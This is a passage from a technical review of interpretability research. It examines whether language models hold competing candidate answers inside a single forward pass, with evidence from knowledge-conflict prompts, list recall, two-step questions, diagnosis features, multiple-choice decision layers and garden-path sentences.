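In a second re-examination, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) first checked whether the models knew the facts. Without the false statement, GPT-2 ranked the true word first on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia on 9,137. The main results for both models held up after the datasets were rebuilt: attention outweighed the MLPs, a few late heads dominated, and the heads that favoured the fact did so by lowering the false word's score. GPT-2 still gave the false answer on 95 per cent of prompts.

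The finding about where the fact is stored was less consistent across prompts and models. In prompts about arts and entertainment, which rarely contain the answer, neither answer was strong at the subject position in GPT-2. In Pythia and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the fact was easiest to read at the end of the first "was developed by". This is unsurprising, because the model is predicting the next word there and has not yet seen "Google".

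The effect of the suppressing heads varied even more. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model favoured the fact over the false statement, before and after a fivefold boost to the heads that promote the fact.

| Model | Prompt | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | same sentence twice | 4% | 50% | Ortu and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small | "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" | 22% | 77% | Campregher and colleagues |
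| GPT-2 small | false statement, then a question | 50% | 64% | Dotsinski and colleagues |
| Pythia-6.9B | same sentence twice | 30% | 50% | Ortu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | same sentence twice | 15% | 22% | Dotsinski and colleagues |

Turning the second sentence into a question helped GPT-2 favor the remembered fact about as much as editing its attention heads did. Much of the false word's strength in the original design therefore comes from the repeated sentence, which encourages the model to copy. In Llama, either more heads share the work of choosing between the two answers, or the logit lens misses the important heads. About half of each answer's final logit appeared in Llama's last layer, and Dotsinski and colleagues could not explain why.

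The subject area matters as well. In GPT-2, the boost put the fact ahead only for cars, computers and telecoms, where the hints are common. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia, L24H5, that favours the false word when the answer is a place and the fact when the answer is a language. Its average Δ over all the prompts is 0.03, so it would look irrelevant in an analysis of averages. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) report similar reversals in Gemma-2b in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. They identified the four heads whose removal most increased the false answer when a single sentence stated the falsehood. Removing two of those heads reduced the false answer when a persuasive paragraph stated the falsehood instead.

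In newer models, which answer the model gives can depend almost entirely on phrasing. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, told 31 models that a country's capital was some other city and then prompted them for the capital. When the prompt ended with a plain question, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital. When it ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name, the model gave the remembered capital 95 per cent of the time. Both answers were clearly available to the model, but comparing two prompts can't show that it held both during one forward pass.

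### Weakening the fact at its source

The heads discussed so far act at the last position, but a false statement can also interfere with recall earlier. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, studied models that accept both text and images. They gave each model a false statement about a person, building or artwork, then asked about that subject using either its name or a picture. Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered country for 2 per cent of buildings named in the question and 83 per cent of those shown in a picture.

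To explain the gap, the researchers stopped the name's position from attending to the false statement, starting with the earliest layers. The models then shifted strongly towards the remembered answer. Most of this shift disappeared when the researchers also held the MLPs at that position to their original outputs. So the false statement normally weakens the MLPs' recall of the fact at the name's position. The models need more layers to recognise a picture, and by then much of the recall has already happened. When the researchers copied the picture's states from later layers, where it is better recognised, back into the first layer, the remembered answer became much rarer.

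This complicates the explanation based on GPT-2. The remembered fact may already be weak when it reaches the last position, so a researcher who looks only there would see the last stage of the competition between the two answers but miss part of what causes the outcome.

### How the case does on the three tests

The design almost guarantees success on the first test, which is to read several candidates on a single input. The prompt supplies one answer and the researchers choose facts that supply the other, so finding both is weak evidence about prompts with no built-in conflict. The same applies when a user's stated opinion supplies the rival answer. The logit curves are also averages over thousands of prompts, and they follow only the two answers, without an unrelated company name as a control. There are single examples, and *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025)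 reports one in which the model LLaVA-NeXT was given a picture of a wolf howling at the sun and the text "The wolf is howling at the". The model gave "sun" a probability of 26 per cent and "moon" 17 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for "moon" without the picture.

The evidence on separate effects is mixed. Copy suppression is a good argument against a single graded state, because a late head responds to one specific predicted word and lowers its logit, leaving the other answer's largely unchanged. Researchers can also weaken the remembered answer separately. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) found a head in Pythia-1.4b that promotes remembered capitals. Reversing its contribution made the model give the false capital 88 per cent of the time and the remembered one 4 per cent. Strengthening the remembered answer was harder.

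Boosting GPT-2's suppressing heads is a weaker test than it seems. They sit in the last two layers, and McDougall and colleagues found that most of L10H7's effect goes straight to the output, where lowering the top answer automatically promotes the second. The fact often wasn't second, either. On GPT-2's prompts without a hint, a third word came first about twice as often as the fact did, though GPT-2 may never have learned some of those facts. The result in Pythia is modest but more convincing. Its share of true answers on prompts without a hint rose from about 30 to 40 per cent. Pythia's suppressing heads lie further from the output, so later layers can respond to the change, and Pythia had learned more of the facts to begin with.

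Removing the copying heads also leaves L10H7 with no copied word to suppress, and the loss of that suppression partly cancels the effect of the removal. McDougall and colleagues call such compensation self-repair. In a related GPT-2 task, L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair. An edit that changes the output only slightly may therefore have removed a candidate that mattered a great deal.

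Using the logit lens, Fouilhé and colleagues found that the two answers separate clearly only in the second half of the network, in every model family they tested. This is evidence against very early commitment at the last position, although the logit lens can miss early information. But in GPT-2 the false word usually leads from about the middle onwards, and the late suppressing heads only shrink its lead. For a typical GPT-2 prompt, commitment therefore seems to come near the middle, several layers before the output.

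## Lists, two-step questions and diagnoses

When a prompt contradicts a fact the network has learned, the experimenter has supplied one of the two competing answers. Other tasks naturally have several reasonable answers. A request for French cities has dozens of good first answers, a two-step question can have several plausible intermediate answers, and a patient's symptoms often fit more than one disease. These tasks are closer to ordinary use, but the evidence from them is harder to interpret because related words can be active inside a network without being candidate answers.

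### Listing cities without repeating one

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked two 32-layer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. A model could avoid repetition either by checking which answers it has already given and recalling only new ones, or by recalling all the answers every time and suppressing those it has used. Only the second method puts several candidates into one forward pass.

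To find out which method the models use, Yan and Jia measured how much each attention or MLP block adds directly to a word's logit at the last position, as Ortu and colleagues did. They rescaled every block's output by the final layer's scale, which makes the results comparable across layers.

Suppose the model is listing Paris, Lyon and Marseille and is about to write the second city. In the middle layers, attention mostly copies "France" to the last position. The MLPs then raise the scores of all three cities, including Paris, which is already on the list. From about layer 28, both attention and the MLPs lower the score of Paris. Yan and Jia found this pattern, which they call promote-then-suppress, in both models and on all three topics.

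They then used causal tracing to find which earlier words matter. This method adds noise to a word's input vector, which lowers the answer's probability, and then restores the original activity of one component at a time to measure how much of that probability returns. At the second step, the recovery peaked at around 0.55 or above, whether the noise was added to the subject ("France") or the previous answer ("Paris"). Both words clearly matter, but causal tracing does not show what the model uses each one for.

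For attention, Yan and Jia answered this with a method they call Token Lens. An attention block's output mixes information from all earlier positions, and Token Lens isolates the share that comes from chosen words. For each head i, it adds up the value vectors v of those words, which hold the information the head takes from them, weighted by the attention p that the head pays to each:

aᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ

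It then combines the heads as the layer normally does and applies the output step. The result shows, for example, how attention to "Paris" alone changes the logits of "Paris" and "Lyon".

MLPs have no direct access to earlier words, so the researchers studied them with attention knockout. They set the attention from the last position to the chosen words to zero in every layer, then subtracted the MLPs' new logits from the original ones. If the difference for "Lyon" is positive, the MLPs normally use the chosen words to promote "Lyon".

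Using these tools, they found that attention to a previous answer lowers that answer's score, much as GPT-2's copy-suppressing heads do, and that the MLPs amplify the effect. But the MLPs also use the previous answer to promote new ones, so having "Paris" in the list makes the model less likely to repeat it and also helps it recall Lyon and Marseille. Attention heads that often promoted one of the tracked words also tended to suppress one often, so promotion and suppression are not neatly divided between heads.

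This is fairly good evidence that several answers receive support in the same pass, and that the cancelling happens late. But Yan and Jia analysed only prompts on which the model got all three answers right, which were about 70 per cent of the prompts about cities and only 9 to 14 per cent of those about songs and films. Their results therefore don't cover lists the model gets wrong, where answers may compete quite differently. The main curves also average over both models and all three topics. They track only the subject and the three answers the model went on to give, without a control such as a German city.

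A single graded "French city" state could also explain the results, if the model subtracts "Paris" from it later. The suppression is specific to one word, but that word is in the prompt, so this is weak evidence about how the MLPs represented the cities beforehand. A stronger test would remove only Lyon, before the model has written it, and check whether the list goes straight from Paris to Marseille.

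### From colours to first letters

In a list, the candidates that aren't output first usually appear later. A two-step question has only one correct answer, but the model may activate several possible intermediate answers before reaching it. In *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) asked Llama-2-13B for the first letter of a common banana's colour. With the logit lens, they saw "yellow", "brown" and "green" become active in the middle layers. Around layer 30 of 40, the activations of the colours fell and those of the letters y, b and g rose in the same order. They call this distributional reasoning, in which the first step produces a set of weighted intermediate answers and the second step works on the whole set at once.

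They express the second step as a linear equation:

A2 = Q2 × A1

A1 lists the logits of all the possible middle answers at some middle layer, and A2 lists the logits of the possible final answers at the last layer. The matrix Q2 depends on the second question ("what is the first letter?") but not on the subject (the banana). In the simplest case, Q2 would add each colour's score to the total for its first letter. Scores of 6 for yellow, 3 for brown, 2 for green and 1 for blue would then give 6 for y, 4 for b and 2 for g.

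To test the equation, Shalev and colleagues used 6,547 questions of 14 types about the countries where celebrities were born, such as the country's capital or the first digit of its calling code. They fitted Q2 to four-fifths of the questions of each type and used it to predict the rest from the logits of 117 countries. From about two-thirds of the depth onwards, the mean R² was above 0.5, so the country scores accounted for more than half of the variation in the final scores. For calling codes in Llama-2-13B, R² reached 0.86. In the middle layers, the country scores predicted the final scores better, on average, than the final answers' own scores in those layers did.

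Shalev and colleagues also invented 100 people, whose birthplaces the model could not know, and tested them with the matrices already fitted on real celebrities. The predictions were less accurate but still worked to some extent. The mean R² was above 0.3, and for calling codes it was 0.61. They conclude that the model uses the same process even when it makes up its answer.

The fit is weaker evidence of parallel candidates than it looks. Even if every question activated exactly one country, Q2 could learn that Spain goes with 3 and Egypt with 2, and it would predict the final scores well. Calling codes are also an unusually easy case, because the first digit mostly marks a region of the world. For example, 2 covers most of Africa, while 3 and 4 cover Europe. A vague sense of the region would be enough to predict the digit, and even an invented name can suggest a region. The matching order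 of colours and letters is better evidence, since it concerns several candidates on one input.

More importantly, Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test causality. They never weakened "brown" to see whether b would fall, so the two sets of scores could rise together without the second depending on the first.

### Does the second step use the middle answer?

Later experiments have partly filled this gap. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the Jacobian lens, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider component with an ant component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, with replacements drawn at random from the same category, the answer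 changed to match the replacement in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the final answers directly, to check whether the spider direction might have contained a bit of "8". The spider swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than the answer swap, which suggests that the model works out the number of legs from the animal.

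Smaller models give similar results. *MicroLens* (2026) applied the Jacobian lens to Google's Gemma-3-4B on 25 prompts like "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the last position, the state was readable before the capital in 92 per cent of cases, and replacing Texas with California at the word "Dallas" changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models on chains of up to four steps and changed one middle answer at a time while keeping the others fixed. It concludes that the models look up the middle answers layer by layer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar order in another trained model, where the final answer began to rise after layer 5.

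These results support Shalev and colleagues' claim that the second step depends on the first. They are weaker evidence that it depends on several middle answers at once, because a swap can insert an answer that was not there before. To test this with the banana question, an experiment would remove "yellow" and check whether the model answers "b".

Some two-step questions don't seem to involve a middle answer at all. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, examined questions that Llama 3 3B answered correctly and whose separate steps it could also solve. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite was clearly visible in the logit lens, but when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director was not. They scored each example by the best rank the middle answer reached, with 1 for first place, 0.5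 for second and so on. Most examples (82 per cent) scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, meaning they showed either almost no middle answer or a clear one.

Whether the model skipped the middle step depended largely on geometry. It tended to skip the step when one fixed shift could bring a question's input vectors close to the output directions of the answers. Distributional reasoning therefore can't be a general account of two-step questions, because many of them produce no visible set of middle answers to work on. A lens can miss a candidate, but Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second way of reading the states, and interventions supported those results.

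In questions with more than two steps, the final answer can become readable before the first middle answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested questions with up to four steps using Patchscopes, a method that copies an internal state into a second prompt and has the model describe it in words. On four-step questions in Llama-3-8B, the final answer became readable at the last position at layer 4.2 on average, and the first middle answer became readable at the subject at layer 5.6. On two-step questions, the middle answer came first, as usual. Liu and colleagues describe recall as "a superposition of probabilistic reasoning paths".

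They also replaced early states with states from a run in which they had added noise to the subject. In GPT-J, the weaker model, this reduced the probability of the right answer more at the last few words of the question than at the subject. The effect at the last words was much smaller in Llama. An early guess therefore seems to influence the answer, mainly in the weaker model.

Such paths can all lead to the same answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" partly through Texas and partly through a shortcut. Several routes to one answer are parallel processing, but they don't produce a second candidate answer.

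This evidence comes mostly from questions that models get right, and two-step recall is hard for them without written reasoning. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that even the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed 39 per cent of the combined questions whose separate steps it could answer. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), two-step recall of birth years began to emerge only in the largest models, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens of text. Most of the other models were close to guessing.

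### Removing a diagnosis

In a medical example, Lindsey and colleagues made the kind of edit that the banana question lacks. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine), both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure.

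To trace where the answer came from, the researchers built an attribution graph. They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoder features and calculated how strongly the features active on this prompt affected one another and the output. Features for preeclampsia were active, although the word is not in the prompt. The pregnancy contributed most to them, followed by the blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which would also explain the pain and the liver results, were active at the same time.

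Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited the preeclampsia features in the original model. This reduced the activity of the features for signs of preeclampsia, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease, the second diagnosis. This result is expected if the model carries both diagnoses in parallel.

The competing candidates here are diagnoses, one step before the output. The two most likely answers are both associated with preeclampsia, so someone who looked only at the output probabilities would see two options and miss the rival diagnosis. This is a good reason to look for runners-up inside a network even when its output probabilities are available.

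The example is still not a complete test. Lindsey and colleagues inhibit features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which is a stronger edit than removing them. They don't report also inhibiting the gallbladder features, which would show whether those features produced the new question. The pain and nausea might have led to "decreased appetite" by another route once preeclampsia was inhibited. They also don't report at what depth preeclampsia became the leading diagnosis.

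It is also a single case with textbook symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they present the successes. In another case, a man had swollen ankles and shortness of breath, and the model proposed asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) were both active, but the listed symptoms contributed only weakly to the acute coronary syndrome features. The researchers could not tell whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses against each other.

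### Related words or rival answers

A simpler explanation for many of these readings is that a word makes related words more likely. People likewise recognise a word faster after reading a related one, which psychologists call semantic priming. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes an experiment with BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Putting "airplane" in front of "I want to become a" made "pilot" more likely than putting "table" or nothing there. Perhaps "brown" and "green" appear beside "yellow" simply because they are related to it. The paper adds that there is no direct evidence that similarity itself causes a model's predictions, although the two are clearly correlated.

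Gurnee and colleagues provide the best support for this objection. They had Claude read lists of words and took a Jacobian lens reading at each comma. After the single word "shark", the reading already included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After a few words from one category, nearly all 80 words on the full list appeared, including those Claude had not read yet. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared at any comma, and one or two at any single layer. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the long readings represent one shared category, which the lens shows as its many members.

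This fits the promotion stage in Yan and Jia's lists well, since the cities of one country are also a category. In their results, attention also promotes "France" in the middle layers and suppresses it from about layer 28, although "France" can't be an answer. So a word promoted in the middle layers isn't necessarily a candidate. Similarly, in one of the medical cases, a woman described a sudden severe headache at the gym, and features for both bleeding around the brain and meningitis were active, although meningitis was not a likely diagnosis. The meningitis features received part of their input from the bleeding features.

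Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that a network may hold fewer candidates than a lens displays. They blended the input vectors of two countries and inserted the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the internal state matched the proportions of the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, it was close to one country or the other, even when the blend was evenly balanced. If the same happens when a model recalls a celebrity's birthplace, many of the extra countries in Shalev and colleagues' readings may appear only because they are similar to the one the model settled on. If it settled on Spain, Portugal would also score fairly high, as would Lisbon alongside Madrid. But a blended input is an artificial kind of uncertainty, and a model may behave differently when it has only partly learned a fact.

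However, similarity doesn't explain the order of the letters well. The letter g has little to do with bananas or with y, except through "green". It seems more likely that the network applied the first-letter step to every active colour, regardless of why it was active. Shalev and colleagues' linear equation treats a related word and a serious rival identically, because each passes its score on to its first letter.

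"Brown" is a candidate, then, if it would win without "yellow". A suitable control would be "monkey", which is closely related to bananas but isn't a colour. If removing "yellow" led the model to answer b and not m, "brown" would count as a runner-up even if it had become active only because it is similar to "yellow". By the same standard, it matters little why the gallbladder features were active in the pregnant patient's case, as long as they produced the question about appetite.

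## Multiple-choice questions and the layer where the ranking settles

A researcher who looks for diagnoses or colours inside a network can miss one or count a related word by mistake. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the prompt lists the candidates and gives each a letter. The model only has to output A, B, C or D, so researchers can rank the same four letters at every layer and find the layer where the final order appears. In some models, the order appears almost all at once. This is the strongest evidence for abrupt commitment in language models, although it may reflect how the model chooses a letter more than how it chooses an answer.

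### Ranking the letters at every layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, ranging from everyday common sense (CommonsenseQA) to graduate-level science (SuperGPQA). They drew 100 questions at random from each set and gave each question four options. At the last position of the prompt, just before the model writes its answer letter, they applied the logit lens and ranked the four letters by logit, with 1 for the highest.

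For each question s, they then took the letter wₛ that the model finally gave and averaged its rank at each layer l over all N questions:

r(l) = (1/N) Σₛ rankₗ(wₛ)

If the early rankings were random, r would be about 2.5. At the last layer it is 1 by definition. The hard decision layer is the layer l where r falls most from the previous layer, so that r(l − 1) − r(l) is largest. The table also shows accuracy, the share of questions on which the correct letter ranks first, because r follows the model's own choice whether it is right or wrong.

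| Model | Questions | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy | Average rank of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | CommonsenseQA | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 2.42 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | SuperGPQA | 25 of 36 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 2.22 → 1.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 2.54 → 1.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SuperGPQA | 23 of 32 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 2.11 → 1.58 |
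| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.97 → 1.36 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | CommonsenseQA | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 2.45 → 1.73 |

The definition would find a "hard decision layer" even in a model that settled gradually, because any curve that falls has a steepest point, so the size of the fall matters. In Qwen, the winner goes from a nearly random rank to first place in a single layer, and later layers hardly change the result. Llama's ranking is much less settled at layer 18. On the other two sets of questions, its winner's average rank there is still 1.42 and 1.97, and its accuracy on CommonsenseQA rises by another 17 points in later layers. Mistral's accuracy is already well above chance before the step.

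Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that one could remove the layers after the step, nearly 44 per cent of those in Llama, and keep competitive accuracy. That seems plausible for Qwen, but judging by their own figures, Llama would probably lose a good deal of accuracy.

Fine-tuning Qwen and Llama on 8,000 to 10,000 further questions from each set did not move the step, except that Llama's step on SuperGPQA shifted from layer 23 to layer 18, where it was for the other sets. Offering three or five options instead of four did not move the step either.

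### What averaging does to the step

If the ranking settles at a different layer for each question, averaging over questions can hide sudden steps, as averaging over trials did with the monkeys' neurons. But averaging can't easily create a sharp step, because the average of gradual changes is also gradual.

Qwen's figures on CommonsenseQA imply that the leading letter changed at layer 25 on most questions. At that layer, the final letter's rank had an average of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 0.10, which is what 100 questions give if the final letter ranks first on 99 and second on one. One layer earlier, the average was 2.42 and the standard deviation 1.07. With only four possible ranks, those two numbers imply that the final letter did not yet rank first on roughly two-thirds of the questions or more.

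For Llama, the eventual winner was probably already near the top on some of the questions that had not yet settled. The average rank of 1.52 alone could mean that about two-thirds of the questions had settled completely and the rest were still random, but that mixture would have a standard deviation of about 0.97, and the reported one is 0.81.

Ranking is more likely than averaging to make a gradual change look like a sudden step. Suppose a letter starts 1.1 logits behind its rival and gains 0.2 on it at every layer. Its rank stays the same for five layers and improves at the sixth, even though the gain there is no larger than before. If the starting gap were similar on every question, the ranks would all change together.

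*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this less worrying because it measured the gaps themselves. It subtracted the highest wrong letter's logit from the correct letter's logit and averaged the result over questions. This margin also rose abruptly, turning positive at layer 18 in Llama3-8B, 19 in Llama2-7B and 30 in Qwen3-4B. The Qwen3-4B figure is five layers later than the hard decision layer for a model of the same name, but the two studies used different questions, and the margin tracks the correct answer rather than the model's choice.

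Shi and colleagues also explain why accuracy is near chance before the step. In about the first 13 layers of Llama3-8B, the same letter leads on almost every question. Always favouring A gives 25 per cent accuracy if the correct answers are evenly spread, just as random guessing would. Between layers 13 and 18, the leading letter starts to vary with the question, but the correct one does not yet lead on average.

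Removing the layers before the step made the models fail, so those layers are necessary, but the models could lose many of the later layers and still choose correctly. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) reached a related result with 28 open models in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*. They estimated how many independent coordinates one needs to describe a layer's states across many questions. This number rose, peaked and fell through the layers, and in most models confident answers appeared close to the peak. The number measures variety between questions, so a peak does not mean that the network holds more candidates for any one question.

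### The answer can come before its letter

A model that answers a multiple-choice question has to choose an option and then find the letter that belongs to it, a step researchers call symbol binding. Ranking the letters can detect a choice only after binding has begun. Before that, the network could already contain the chosen answer in a form that doesn't favor any letter.

Two results in *The Hard Decision Layer* point towards binding. In the first, labelling the options with Roman numerals instead of letters lowered Qwen's accuracy after the step from 0.70 to 0.57 on one set of questions, but its final accuracy was 0.77, slightly higher than with letters. The questions were the same, so the labels probably caused the extra delay. Ordinary numerals gave similar results to letters.

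The other is that Qwen's step stays at layer 25 for both easy and very hard questions. Curth and colleagues found some evidence that harder questions need more layers in puzzles about family relations, which the models answered with a word such as "grandson". In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on short chains of relations began to rise several layers earlier than on long ones. A fixed layer makes more sense if it mainly attaches a label, which is equally difficult however hard the question is.

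Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated the two jobs. They trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B to predict which of four options would win, both at the line break after the last option and at the words "Answer: (" that follow. The probes could identify the winner from the middle layers at the line break, before the model had processed the request for an answer, but only from later layers at the answer words.

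To test whether the probes tracked an option's position or its letter, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order. If "white" is the correct first option but now has the label C, a probe that tracks position should still indicate the first option, while one that tracks the letter should indicate C. The probes tracked position at the line break, but at the answer words they tracked the letter in the late layers. So the network may already represent the answer as "the first option" even when its ranking of the letters is at chance level.

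Patching shows a similar order. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) gave Olmo 7B the same question twice, with the correct answer in a different place each time, and copied the state at the last position from one run to the other. From layer 24 of 32, the copied state was enough to switch the letter the model chose. The largest increases in the letter's logit came later, at layers 26 and 29, so the choice controlled the output before it was clearly visible through the lens.

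With the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, the logit lens on Olmo first showed some probability for A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. The correct label took over abruptly at layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the answer and layer 29 the label at that position. The early "A" is best understood as a code for the first option rather than a rival answer to Q. A researcher who ranked only Q, Z, R and X would put the decision about five layers too late.

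### Whether each option has its own score

If the model chooses an option before it finds the matching letter, the candidates could also compete earlier, at the text of the options. One proposal is a "correct answer feature", a direction in the network's activity that scores each option at the end of its text. The network could then pick the option with the highest score.

A forum post, *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, argues that this cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, and the first option is "rock". The model cannot determine whether "rock" is correct when it processes that option, because the answer depends on the second option and attention covers only the text so far. If the question comes after the options, the same problem arises for every option.

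The post tests this with Llama 3 models that were at least 90 per cent accurate whether the question came before or after the options. Nearly the same attention heads contributed most directly to the correct letter in both orders, which suggests a common mechanism that does not depend on scores stored at the options. However, the same late heads could collect a score when one is available and other information when it isn't. Order also mattered more in some models that the test left out. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 92 to 55 per cent on one set of questions when the question came last, as one would expect if scoring the options while reading them normally helps.

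Wong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for separate scores. At the line break after each option, they found a single direction that distinguishes the option the model will choose from the others. They then took two prompts whose correct answers had different letters and copied only the values along this direction from one prompt to the other, matching the options by letter. This gave a wrong option the score of a correct one and the correct option the score of a wrong one. In Llama, the logit of the newly favoured letter moved 87 per cent of the way to its value in the other prompt, and in Qwen it moved 45 per cent.

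This result comes closer to meeting the second test for parallel candidates than the letter rankings do, because changing the scores of particular options has the expected effect on the output. But the edit raised one score and lowered another at the same time, so it does not show what removing only the winner would do. It also does not show that the losing options are ranked among themselves, which a true runner-up would require.

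Another of their edits complicates the timing, because copying the overall winner's identity at the line break after the last option had almost no effect on the answer letter. The same kind of edit worked well at the final bracket before the answer. Later positions may read the options' individual scores instead of the summary at that line break. Some attention heads have roles that would suit this. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes "decision heads", which read an option's content, and contrasts them with the "correct letter heads" that earlier researchers found in the model Chinchilla, which fetch the option's label.

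### Early guesses in ordinary text

Most text offers no list of options, so a network has to narrow down its whole vocabulary. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) call this process "guess-then-refine". They used the tuned lens to read the top-ranked token at each layer of four models on passages from Wikipedia. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent at the output. Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the early top-ranked tokens.

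These early top-ranked words are poor examples of candidates. If a state contains little information about the next word, a lens trained to predict the final output will do best by predicting a common word, even if the network has made no guess. Gupta and colleagues tested for this bias by training a lens in which the most frequent token had a thousand times less influence. That token still dominated the early readings, so training frequency alone does not explain the pattern. Even so, a suitable noun replacing "the" is weak evidence that one candidate answer displaced another.

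The researchers found a different pattern in multiple-choice questions. In the first half of the network, the valid letters rose to the top together, and in the second half the leading letter kept changing. To check this without a lens, they copied a state from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" into a run on multiple-choice questions. Pythia still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one. The middle layers evidently determine what kind of answer the model gives. When a lens shows the four letters at the top, this may therefore reflect only the format of the task, not support for any of the four answers.

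In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) studied what happens after the top-ranked word settles. They define the k-th saturation layer as the layer after which the word in k-th place no longer changes. In their illustration, "toy" settles in first place, "ball" in second place one layer later, and "ribbon" in third place one layer after that. Across 60,000 tokens of news text in GPT2-XL, the places tended to settle in order of rank. They propose that the network handles each place as a separate task, first finding the best word and then the second best.

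The tendency is fairly weak. The measure of agreement averages 0.187 on a scale from −1 to 1, meaning that about 59 per cent of pairs of places settled strictly in order, with ties counted as failures. The figure was 54 per cent in an untrained copy with random weights. The analysis also included only tokens whose leader had settled within the first 85 per cent of the layers, which favours cases where first place settles early. A simpler explanation would cover both networks. The highest scores in a large vocabulary tend to lie further apart than the ones below them, so small late changes reorder the lower places more easily.

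Their main intervention does not rule this out. They took a state in which a word had already settled in first place and inserted it at another position, where the same word would normally have settled at least ten layers later. The word usually settled at once. States taken from before the word had settled almost never had this effect. Since the inserted state already ranked the right word first, the result mainly shows that later layers keep a settled word in first place.

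The measure records when each rank settles, but doesn't track how a particular word's rank changes across layers. So even if the ordering is real, it doesn't necessarily mean that the runner-up is chosen only after the top answer is fixed. "Ball" may have ranked near the top for many layers, or even first until "toy" overtook it, before it settled in second place. A test of whether "ball" was a competing candidate would track that word through the layers and then remove "toy" before the top rank settles.

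The layer at which second place settles may still help to separate serious alternatives from noise. When GPT2-XL's first choice was wrong, its second choice was correct 32 per cent of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, but 17 per cent of the time if it kept changing until the last layer. Part of this gap may come from the text, because easy words settle sooner. Gupta and colleagues found that words such as "the" first ranked top at around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs did so closer to layer 20. A fair comparison would match early-settling and late-settling runners-up for how predictable the correct word was.

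## Sentences with two readings

A multiple-choice prompt lists its candidates, but most text leaves them implicit. The fragment "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma, which makes "the bill" the object of "signed". It could also continue with "was", as in "After the politician signed the bill was sent to the printer", where "signed" has no object and "the bill" begins the main clause. Linguists call the full sentence a garden-path sentence because most readers assume the wrong structure until they reach a later word, here "was". The candidates are the two structures, or parses, and each allows many next words.

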